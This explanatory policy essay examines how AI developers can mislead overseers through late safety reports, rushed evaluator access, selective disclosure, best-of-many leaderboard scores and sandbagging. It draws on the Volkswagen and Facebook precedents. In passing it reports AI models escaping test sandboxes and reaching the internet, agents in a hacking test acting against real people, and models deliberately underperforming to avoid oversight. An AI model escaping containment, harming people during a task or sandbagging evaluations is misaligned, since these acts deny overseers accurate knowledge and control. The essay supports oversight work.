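Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a *model card*, the document in which it usually reports safety tests. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. At the summit, Google and other companies pledged to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in testing. The dates below come from TIME and from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI.

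| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model |
| 3 April | Its head of product for Gemini says there is no model card because the release is "experimental" |
| 9 April | Google does not answer Fortune's questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute took part in testing |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card that does not mention outside testers |
| 28 April | A 17-page update mentions outside testers but does not name them |
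| 29 August | 60 British parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its pledge |

In a letter organised by PauseAI, the parliamentarians called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to publish safety reports on a set timeline and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI", the institute. It then told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

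A 22-day delay was late by the standard of the time, but not unique. OpenAI usually published a safety report on the day of a launch, but its Deep Research tool also went 22 days without one that February. PauseAI UK's director said the group had focused on Google because the company's AI lab is in London, so the letter is not evidence that Google was the worst offender.

Google's justification was poor. It described an experimental release as a limited one, meant to gather feedback before the full launch. But days earlier, it had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. It also said it had already run the safety tests, so it had results to report.

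It is less clear whether the delay fits an intention to inform. The results, when they came out, were not very alarming. They showed "significant" gains in areas such as hacking, but not dangerous ability, so Google had little to gain by hiding them. It looks more like Google hurried to launch and left the model card for later.

Google's silence about the institute is harder to excuse. Google took nearly five months to answer a question it could have answered in one sentence, and the answer was embarrassing. It may have needed the institute's permission to speak, but it could have said so in April. PauseAI draws a similar distinction in its own document, arguing that the late report broke only the spirit of the pledge, while the silence about government testing broke an explicit promise.

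That spring, by contrast, OpenAI announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was not at the frontier, according to Nolan. People could dispute that reason, but OpenAI did not keep them waiting for a report.

### Evaluators who arrive too late

A developer can also give evaluators access so late that they cannot affect a launch. Charnock and colleagues found that some evaluators had no access before release, while others had more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week is enough to run existing tests, but evaluators need longer to design new ones or rerun those that failed for technical reasons.

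Long evaluations take up the developer's staff time and can delay a release, so a short one is not proof of bad faith. The overseer should ask when the model was ready to test. If the developer's own engineers had used it for two months before the evaluators were given five days with it, the evaluators could have started sooner.

Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic bypassed the institute for the first time when it released the model in September 2026. Anthropic said only a set of American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The institute did test OpenAI's Astra around the same time, which made Anthropic look less cooperative by comparison.

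Another explanation emerged later that month, when Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the Astra test, so the request may not fully explain what Anthropic did. But when a company holds back a model at its government's request, the delay is weak evidence about its motives, because a sincere company might well do the same.

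Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* that the request also affected the models both companies released on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The Trump administration had reportedly reversed the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A developer that kept a later model from the institute would need a reason other than the request.

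Overseers can cause delays too. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and was ready to resume most of its testing only around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a model released during that period lacked one of these evaluations, its developer was not necessarily to blame.

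### Serial questions and missed dates

Outsiders rarely see a developer stall by asking for clarification, because regulators' correspondence is usually confidential. Suppose the AI Office asks for all tests of a model's hacking ability. On day 10 the developer asks what counts as a test. On day 24 it asks whether to include unfinished tests, and on day 40 whether summaries will do. Each question is reasonable, but the developer could have asked all three on day 10. It could also have sent the finished tests immediately, since nobody doubted that the request covered them. Volkswagen similarly held off American regulators for more than a year by giving one technical explanation after another for its cars' emissions.

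Missed dates are easier to see. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. It came out in August. xAI had released its Grok 4 model in July, so nobody could check that launch against the finished rules. Writing the framework may have taken longer than expected, but xAI could have said so in May and given a new date.

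OpenAI's missing risk tiers are a similar case, except that the promise applied to each new launch. Forlini and her co-author found no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. One omission could be an oversight, but OpenAI still gave no reason for the third, about four months after making the promise.

### Comparing response times

An overseer that sends many requests can measure delay more systematically. Suppose a regulator sends a developer 40 requests in a year, and half the answers turn out to be damaging to the company. The developer took a median of 6 days to send the harmless answers and 31 days to send the damaging ones. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

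The gap makes a general shortage of staff unlikely, because an understaffed company would be slow with everything. But it doesn't show that the developer was stalling, because the questions with damaging answers may also have been harder. Finding out how often a model deceived its users may take weeks of analysis and often embarrasses the company, while a question about which version is on sale is easy to answer and rarely embarrassing.

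The regulator can check this by sorting the requests by difficulty. The table shows two developers, each with medians of 6 and 31 days. For simplicity, all the requests in a cell took the same time.

| Type of request | Developer A, harmless | Developer A, damaging | Developer B, harmless | Developer B, damaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing document | 17 requests, 6 days | 3 requests, 6 days | 17 requests, 6 days | 17 requests, 31 days |
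| New analysis | 3 requests, 31 days | 17 requests, 31 days | 3 requests, 12 days | 3 requests, 40 days |

Developer A takes 6 days to find a document and 31 days to analyse something new, whatever the answer turns out to be, so the difficulty of the request explains the whole 25-day difference. Developer B takes 25 days longer to hand over a document when it is damaging, which difficulty doesn't explain.

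The person who sorts the requests by difficulty should not know how long each answer took, or they may be tempted to label the slow ones easy. The regulator must also count requests that are still open. Otherwise a developer that never sends its worst documents will look faster than one that sends them late.

Developer B could still be acting in good faith. Companies check bad news more carefully, and a surprising score can be a good reason to rerun a test. The regulator should ask what happened during the extra 25 days. The delay is harder to excuse if an executive had the finished document for most of that time than if engineers were rerunning the test.

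Launch dates can also help show whether a delay was deliberate. Suppose Developer B released four models that year, and 12 of its 20 damaging answers arrived in the week after a release. Those four weeks make up about 8% of the year, so you would expect only one or two of the answers to fall there by chance. If the harmless answers don't cluster in the same way, the developer was probably holding back the damaging ones until after its launches.

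Suppose 10% of sincere developers and 50% of strategic ones would behave like Developer B. A regulator that was 60% confident that the company was sincere should then lower its estimate to about 23%. Developer A's record should barely change the original 60% estimate.

### Rushed evaluations

A rushed evaluation can have the same effect as a late answer, because the company launches the model before outsiders know enough about it. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) relayed an April 2025 Financial Times report, citing eight people, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models. Testers were given six months with GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one tester said, as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests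 in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

Six months may be the wrong baseline, because GPT-4 was a large advance that was hard to predict, and testers have since built tools they can reuse. The quality of access also matters. OpenAI says it has given outside testers early versions of its models, some with fewer safeguards, and let several groups read the models' reasoning. A week with that access may reveal more than a month with the public version, although an early version can differ from the released one.

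The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed the shortened testing on competition, which would also put pressure on a sincere developer. But a sincere developer would tell readers that it had cut the testing short. An overseer should check whether the developer reported in the system card how many days the evaluators had and which tests they could not finish.

### What fixed deadlines change

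A legal deadline limits the harm that stalling can do, but it also makes response times less revealing. Suppose a new law gives developers 30 days to answer any request. Developer B can legally send every damaging answer on day 30. If it learns that the regulator compares response times, it can delay the harmless answers until day 30 too, so that both kinds take equally long. The regulator learns less about Developer B's motives but gets the most damaging documents sooner than it would without a deadline, which is probably a good trade. It can also penalise a developer for missing the deadline without proving that the developer was stalling.

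Rules on access should set a minimum period. Under a voluntary American framework, developers could give federal agencies access to some models for "up to 30 days", according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026). A developer that allowed two days would stay within that limit. The European code's recommendation of at least twenty working days for outside evaluators is more useful because a developer that allows less has to explain why.

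Another option is to schedule the evaluation independently of the launch, so that a developer has less to gain from stalling. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers let the evaluators examine their most capable internal models during a fixed window from 16 February to 16 March.

Developers can also dispute when a reporting period begins. California gives them 15 days to report a safety incident after discovering it, so a company can postpone the deadline by investigating slowly. To judge the timing of OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face break-in, for example, an overseer would need to know when the company understood what its models had done.

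California now requires a report by the day of release. Under a rule like that, Google's 22-day gap would have been a breach whatever the motive. A developer could still argue, as Google did, that an "experimental" version was not a real release. The British parliamentarians asked Google to close that loophole by counting a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it.

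## Selective disclosure: when true statements mislead

A developer can answer every question on time and still mislead an overseer by choosing which true things to say. This is called *selective disclosure*. Suppose a developer runs five tests of its model's hacking ability. The model does badly on the first four and breaks into a company network on the fifth, and the developer reports only the first four. Every number in the report is correct, but readers will conclude that the model is a poor hacker.

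### Lying, secrecy and not having looked

An overseer can catch a lie by checking the statement. But rerunning the four reported tests would only confirm their results, so the overseer has to find out what else the developer knew.

Withholding information is often justified, for example to keep the details of a bioweapons test from spreading or to protect trade secrets. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting information by who should receive it. Only governments would get the details of how developers train their models. Risk assessments and reports of accidents and near misses would also go to outside experts and participating developers. The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap, since a method for making a model behave well can be both a safety measure and a commercial secret.

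An overseer can use the same idea to test a developer's claim that it must keep something secret. If publication is the real danger, the developer should be willing to show the material to a government institute with secure computers. It should also be as secretive about good results as about bad ones. A developer that publishes its biology score when the score is reassuring and cites security when it isn't is probably being selective. This comparison works better for scores than for transcripts, because a transcript of a model explaining how to grow a pathogen is more dangerous to publish than a transcript of it refusing.

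A developer that never ran the fifth hacking test may have been careless, but it has reported everything it knows. Outsiders can't distinguish its report from that of a developer that ran the test and withheld the result.

### Why silence should give a bad result away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published arguments that hiding bad news should not work. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* uses the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label says "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty.

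Economists call this *unravelling*, because the developers with the best results publish first and those with worse results follow in turn. Suppose many developers run the same safety test, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with higher scores being safer. At first only those above 90 publish. The silent ones then average 45, so a developer with a score of 60 looks better if it publishes. Once everyone above 45 has published, the silent ones average 22.5, and those between 22.5 and 45 have a reason to publish too. This continues until only the developers with the very lowest scores have nothing to gain by publishing.

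This argument assumes that the audience knows the developer has a result and can check a disclosure without spending time or money. Overseers of AI usually don't know whether a developer has a result. If the argument worked in practice, a ban on false statements would be enough, without any law requiring developers to publish.

### Why developers can hide results anyway

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye examined why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. If investors aren't sure whether a manager has a forecast, a manager who withholds a bad one looks the same to them as a manager who has none.

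The size of the effect follows from a short calculation, which adapts the general version in Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Scores again run evenly from 0 to 100. Call the chance that a developer has no result *p*. A developer with a result publishes it if the score is at least some threshold *T* and otherwise stays silent. The overseer sees only the silence, which can arise in two ways:

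- The developer has no result. This happens with probability *p*, and such models would score 50 on average.
- The developer has a result below *T*. This happens with probability (1 − *p*) × *T*/100, and such models score *T*/2 on average.

The overseer's best estimate for a silent developer is the average of these two groups, weighted by their probabilities:

estimate = [50*p* + (1 − *p*) × *T*²/200] ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *T*/100]

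A developer whose score is exactly *T* must do equally well by publishing or by staying silent, so the estimate has to equal *T*. Setting them equal and rearranging gives:

*p* × (50 − *T*) = (1 − *p*) × *T*²/200

If there is a 50% chance that the developer has a result, *p* is 0.5 and the equation becomes *T*² + 200*T* − 10,000 = 0, so *T* is about 41.4. A developer that scored 35 stays silent, and the overseer treats it as if it had scored about 41. The table gives *T* for three values of *p*, along with the share of silent developers that are hiding a result.

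| Chance that the developer has a result | It hides scores below | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

The calculation treats every developer as strategic. If half of them are sincere and publish whatever they find, the strategic half can hide slightly more at the 50% level, up to about 45, because a silent developer is then less likely to be hiding something.

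Disclosure can also harm a developer, which gives even one with decent results a reason to keep quiet. Suppose everyone knows that a developer has a result, but publishing it would reveal enough about the model to do harm equivalent to losing 10 points. The developer then publishes only if its score is at least 10 points above what others would assume if it stayed silent. If developers hide scores below a threshold *T*, the hidden scores average *T*/2. At the threshold, *T* − 10 = *T*/2, so developers hide scores below 20. A confidential channel to the government, like the one Kolt and colleagues propose, might reduce the loss to 2 points and the threshold to 4.

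### Registering tests in advance

The table suggests that overseers should make it hard for developers to claim that they have no result. A law can require certain tests, so that every developer must have a score. Before running a test, developers can also register it by filing its name, the model version and the date. If no score appears, the overseer knows one is missing and can ask for it.

Medicine shows how much a list like this can reveal. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with the journal record. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that nearly every trial had succeeded. The researchers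 could count the unpublished trials because the agency already had a list. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points to medicine and aviation as fields where compulsory disclosure and independent audits supply information that private incentives don't.

If developers have to register every test publicly, they may stop running experiments that could embarrass them, and everyone will know less. A sensible compromise would be to register the required tests publicly and let developers report exploratory ones in confidence.

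### What AI developers leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and outsiders report about seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. It covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scores each for detail, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (an evaluation that a reader could fully understand). Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

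That gap probably overstates the difference. The researchers found outside studies by searching for the seven subjects, so they included a paper on bias because it covered bias in some depth, while they included developers' reports regardless of what they covered.

The trend over time is better evidence because it compares developers with their own past practice. Reports released in the third quarter of 2022 scored an average of 2.25 on environmental costs, and those released three years later averaged 0.18. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest. These developers had reported such things before, so inability doesn't explain why they stopped.

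The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common this is, but they are unusually direct evidence of motive.

Other gaps have more innocent causes. Only about 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of data workers and moderators, but the field has no reliable way to measure those conditions. Also, a developer that hides social effects, such as its electricity use, may still be open about whether its model can help build a weapon.

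Missing detail is widespread in technical results too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 test results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt. Both developers and outsiders left out such settings, so most of this looks like poor habits rather than concealment. But these habits help a developer that does want to conceal something, because its omissions don't stand out. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had no second figure to compare.

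Unravelling also needs an audience that penalizes developers for not disclosing, and users of AI models don't seem to do that. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card, and about three quarters had some safety information. But a card's coverage depended on who had made the model and had almost no relation to how often people downloaded it. The study measured coverage by counting keywords, which doesn't distinguish a serious evaluation from a standard disclaimer. Even so, developers apparently lose few users by publishing cards that cover little.

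### Publishing the best of several scores

A developer can also be selective by running a test many times and publishing the best result. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The site turns these votes into scores and ranks the models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests and found that the site let developers test several unreleased versions of a model privately and then publish only the score of the version they chose. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, just before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images.

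Every score is partly luck, because it depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. The highest of several scores therefore overstates the model's ability, on average. To test this, the researchers secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

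Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions. It also noted that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped. They did, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can choose the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. Arena's other points are stronger. It estimated that the advantage was only about 11 points after 50 tests and disappeared as new votes came in after release. And when the versions really differ, a developer that picks the best one gives the public a better model.

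Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought the reply missed the main point, that developers could quietly withdraw the versions that did badly. The public never learned how many attempts a high score had taken. That spring, the site also said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. By April 2026, Arena had only partly followed this recommendation. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers can still test several versions privately and see the results. Arena now marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which removes most of the luck from the published score, but the failed attempts remain hidden.

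Hidden attempts could matter much more in a safety test. Suppose a hypothetical model complies with 10% of dangerous requests. Its developer tests it ten times, each time with 100 new requests, and publishes only the lowest result. On average that result will be about 6%, even though the model is no safer. An overseer can prevent this by asking how many times the developer ran the test and what the result was each time.

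### Facebook and WhatsApp

The European Commission has punished Facebook for misleading it about what Facebook's systems could do. When the company asked for permission to buy WhatsApp in 2014, officials wanted to know whether it could link people's accounts on the two services. Facebook said in its application, and again in reply to a written question, that it could not reliably do this automatically. The Commission approved the purchase that October.

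In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The European Commission investigated and found that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It fined Facebook €110 million (*Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017).

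Facebook could have believed its original statement, since a company can know a way to match accounts and sincerely doubt that it is reliable. The Commission didn't have to decide whether it did. Staff knew that matching was possible and the company knew that this mattered to the investigation, so the breach was "at least negligent", which was enough for a fine. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it told the AI Office that its model could not carry out a cyberattack alone while its engineers had logs of the model doing so.

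Facebook did raise the subject itself before the announcement. In June 2016 it sent the Commission a paper about planned features that used a form of matching "not widely available in 2014", according to the European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*. This is weak evidence of good faith, because the new features were about to reveal the matching anyway. In March 2017 Facebook admitted that it had been negligent and gave up its right to a hearing, and the Commission reduced the fine. Without that cooperation the fine could have been more than twice as large, according to JD Supra.

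The misleading answers did not change the outcome in 2014, because officials had also concluded that the purchase would not harm competition even if Facebook could match the accounts. AI overseers could protect themselves in the same way. If a developer says that its model can't work for days without supervision, the overseer can ask whether the safeguards would be good enough if the model could. If they would be, the overseer doesn't need to know whether the claim is true.

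The Commission discovered the problem only because Facebook launched a visible product two years later. A developer that hides a dangerous ability may never launch anything that exposes it.

### The penalty on candour

Developers that disclose bad news can end up worse off than those that say nothing. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, by July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed *containment failures*, cases in which a model escaped its isolated test environment. OpenAI's account of the break-in at Hugging Face drew severe criticism. One campaigner said a foreign state that did the same would face talk of espionage and sanctions. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI faced no such questions about their own models because they had disclosed nothing comparable.

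Some of this candour was hardly voluntary. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, and an investigation might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of openness, because outsiders would have had more trouble discovering what happened. An Anthropic researcher had challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to escape and send a message, and the model did so and then went on to reach the wider internet.

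No law required either company to tell the public, and KQED noted that California's requirement to report incidents to the state excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The other developers' silence therefore has at least three possible explanations: nothing happened, something happened but nobody noticed, or someone noticed and the company didn't disclose it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little an overseer can learn from such silence. Suppose 30% of developers have had a containment failure, and 40% of those disclose it. Developers without a failure have nothing to disclose. About 20% of the silent developers have had a failure, so silence lowers the overseer's estimate only from 30% to 20%. If critics attack developers that disclose, and only 10% of those with a failure do so, the figure for silent developers rises to 28%, and silence offers almost no reassurance.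 If a well-enforced law raised disclosure to 95%, the figure would fall to 2%.

A duty to report incidents therefore makes a developer's silence reassuring, because the overseer has no reason to think that this particular developer has had an accident. Silence after a developer registers a test is suspicious, because the overseer knows that the test should have produced a score.

An overseer can infer even less about motive from silence, because a sincere developer with no incident to report and a strategic developer hiding one would both be silent. An overseer can learn more by asking every developer the same question on the same day, for example whether any model has left its test environment since January, and how the developer would know. The second part matters because a company that doesn't monitor its tests can honestly answer no. The AI Office could put this in a formal request, and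 an institute without that power could publish which developers answered. A refusal alone would not justify inferring that there had been an incident.

Overseers can also make candour less risky. The researchers who studied social-impact reporting suggest *safe harbours*, legal protection for developers that report problems in good faith. American aviation has had one since the 1970s. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Kolt and colleagues also suggest sharing reported safety information only with developers that contribute their own.

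A safe harbour for AI developers should protect them for reporting an incident without changing who is responsible for the harm. OpenAI should not be worse off for explaining how its models reached Hugging Face, but Hugging Face should still be able to claim compensation for the damage. Journalists and overseers who compare developers' safety records can also help by listing the number of containment failures as unknown, instead of zero, for a developer that doesn't report them.

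## Sandbagging: when a developer lets its model underperform in tests

A developer can register every test and publish every score, yet still mislead an overseer by deliberately letting its model score below its real ability. This is called *developer sandbagging*. Suppose a company knows that its model can break into 30 of the 50 networks in a hacking test, but makes sure that it breaks into only 10 in the official run. Even though the company reports that result accurately, the overseer underestimates the model.

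*An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* defines sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". This means that someone expects to benefit from the low score, and that the model could have done significantly better with the best elicitation available. Nobody can be certain of having found a model's best performance, so the article suggests comparing the score with what a well-resourced group could get the model to do in a set period. In one of its examples, an imaginary company called WordMill finds in private tests that its model is much better than people at changing political opinions. WordMill makes sure the model does badly on the EU's persuasion test, and political parties are soon using the model on voters.

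### Other reasons for a misleading score

A model may underperform of its own accord. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes models that deliberately do badly in tests to hide what they can do, often to avoid further oversight. The model may then be deceiving the developer as well as the overseer. But if the developer's engineers notice the signs and keep quiet because the low score is convenient, the developer is sandbagging too.

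Weak elicitation can produce the same low score unintentionally. A small company may have two testers and no money for long runs. The test may also be too narrow. In another example from the sandbagging article, neither the model nor its developer holds anything back, but the model does badly on programming tests that use only Python, and a month later someone discovers that it is very good at other languages.

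A developer can also tune a model to look better than it is, for example by training it on questions that resemble a commercial benchmark. Developers usually want high scores on commercial benchmarks and on tests of good behaviour, and low scores on tests of dangerous ability. An overseer should therefore check any score that suits the developer, high or low.

The most difficult case is a developer that suspects its test is too weak and doesn't improve it. If it keeps the weaker test because it knows a better one would probably raise the score, it is letting the model underperform on purpose. A developer that never thought about the question is careless instead, but it would publish the same score.

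### What a low score is worth

Suppose a safety framework requires extra safeguards once a model completes half of a set of hacking tasks. A developer can immediately start selling a model that scores 48%, but may have to delay one that scores 52% by two months while engineers build the safeguards.

A low score can also spare a developer outside scrutiny. Signatories to the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must normally have independent evaluators test a model, but the code exempts models that are at least as safe as a suitable older one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk, and must allow a wide margin for measurement error, but it assesses for itself whether the model qualifies.

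Developers also have reasons not to sandbag. Security firms want models that are good at finding software flaws, so a developer may prefer to advertise an ability that its framework treats as dangerous. A developer that sandbagged would also have to trust every engineer who knew the real score to keep it secret. Some developers have made choices that raised their models' scores or risk ratings. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cybersecurity without proof that it was, and counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes.

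### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The best-documented precedent comes from the car industry. A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new car model in the United States. It submits its own test results, and the agency repeats some of the tests in a laboratory, where the car drives on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds.

In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes and accepted the statement of facts in its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the Department of Justice. According to the statement, managers realised in about 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that met strict new American limits on nitrogen oxide pollution and still attracted enough buyers. Employees created software that recognised the official test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Some engineers objected, but at a meeting that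 November a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests for years. Then the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on the road. The researchers tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. By the spring of 2014, they had found that the two Volkswagens emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The BMW met its targets, so the Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (2016) concluded that compliance was technically feasible.

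California's air regulator and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain the difference, and their questions became more specific. The company formed a task force to answer them. Its supervisors decided to conceal the software "while appearing to cooperate", in the words of the plea agreement. The regulators heard only what is in the middle column of this table.

| Date | What Volkswagen told regulators | What its staff knew or did |
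|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Nothing yet about the cause | They presented a supervisor with the likely fines if regulators discovered the software |
| Around 2014 | A software update would improve the cars | The update also made the cheating software better at recognising a test |
| October 2014 | Driving patterns and technical issues explained the road results | They knew that the software explained them |
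| March 2015 | Its larger diesel engines did not have the same problem | Those engines contained cheating software too |
| August 2015 | It was still discussing possible causes | Supervisors approved a script for continuing the concealment |

In December 2014 Volkswagen agreed to recall 500,000 cars, according to Autoblog's *How Volkswagen cheating probe developed* (2015). Groden's *Regulators were skeptical about Volkswagen for months* (2015) reports that the company had described the problem as an easily solved technical glitch. To an outsider this looked like cooperation, because the company was attending meetings, offering explanations and paying for repairs.

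California tested the repaired cars itself, starting in May 2015. On 8 July it told Volkswagen that the recall had reduced emissions "to some degree" but that the cars still failed, according to LA Weekly's *Why did it take California officials 18 months to act*. The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August a Volkswagen employee, against his supervisors' instructions, told California officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently in the laboratory than on the road. On 3 September a supervisor admitted that the company had installed a *defeat device*, the legal term for a system that weakens pollution controls in normal driving. He falsely implied that he had only just learned of it.

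The EPA announced the violation on 18 September. It covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen still denied that its larger engines contained forbidden software, and admitted it only later in the autumn.

### What separated error from intent

The road tests revealed a problem but didn't establish that it was intentional. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) notes that a defeat device doesn't always mean someone tried to deceive. Engineers may have made poor design decisions or failed to understand how parts of the engine interact.

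Later evidence made the innocent explanations less likely. The BMW's results suggested that the limits were achievable, and the failed recall cast doubt on the glitch story. But evidence from inside the company settled the matter. Once Volkswagen had admitted what the software did, investigators could read the emails and reconstruct the meetings in which engineers objected and supervisors overruled them. Some employees had deleted documents just before the company told staff to preserve them. The company later recovered many of the files and reported the deletions, and prosecutors gave it some credit for cooperating.

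The regulators got Volkswagen's admission before they could prove fraud. Volkswagen needed a certificate for each new car model, and the regulators could refuse to grant one until the company explained the test results. An AI regulator with the power to hold back a model's release could also refuse approval until the developer explained its test results.

The EPA had missed the cheating partly because it relied on standard tests whose details the company knew. It now also uses variations on those tests and measures emissions on the road, and has caught other manufacturers this way. AI evaluators can similarly keep some of their tests private and change them between models.

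The comparison with Volkswagen is limited because a model's measured ability depends partly on the tester's skill, so two honest teams can get quite different scores. A car's emissions on a given road are a physical quantity, and Volkswagen's cars exceeded a legal limit by a factor of up to 40.

### Gaps that outsiders can observe

The nearest equivalent of the road tests is an independent score on the developer's own test. A large gap between that score and the developer's is a reason to investigate, but honest testers disagree too. The outside firm Irregular and the US government's testing centre, neither of which built GPT-5.3-Codex, formed different impressions of its hacking ability when they gave it different tasks.

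An overseer can also compare a model's test results with the abilities its developer advertises. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its model cannot work for long without supervision, but advertises that it can rebuild a customer's software overnight. Because advertising can be exaggerated, the regulator should ask for the evidence behind the claim. If that evidence is good, the developer's safety team should have used it when assessing the model.

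The released model may differ from the one the developer tested, because developers often continue training or add tools after testing. Evaluators can repeat some of the tests on the released version. Charnock and colleagues point out that safety filters and usage limits can hide a public model's full ability, so a low public score is not very reassuring. A public score well above the developer's is more informative, because those restrictions should have lowered it.

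Differences in effort between commercial and safety tests are easier to check because nobody has to run a dangerous test. Suppose a developer gives its model ten attempts at each problem and a full set of software tools in a commercial coding benchmark, but only one attempt and few tools in a hacking test. The developer has shown that it knows how to get more out of the model. The safety team may have a smaller budget, but the company's managers set that budget and could raise it.

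Published reports provide some evidence of how thoroughly a developer tested its model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about their elicitation with what the EU code requires. It notes, for example, whether a developer reported varying how much computation a model could use on a task. The comparison covers only what developers disclosed, so a developer that tested thoroughly but wrote little about it would look worse than it was.

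### Twelve successes or twenty-seven

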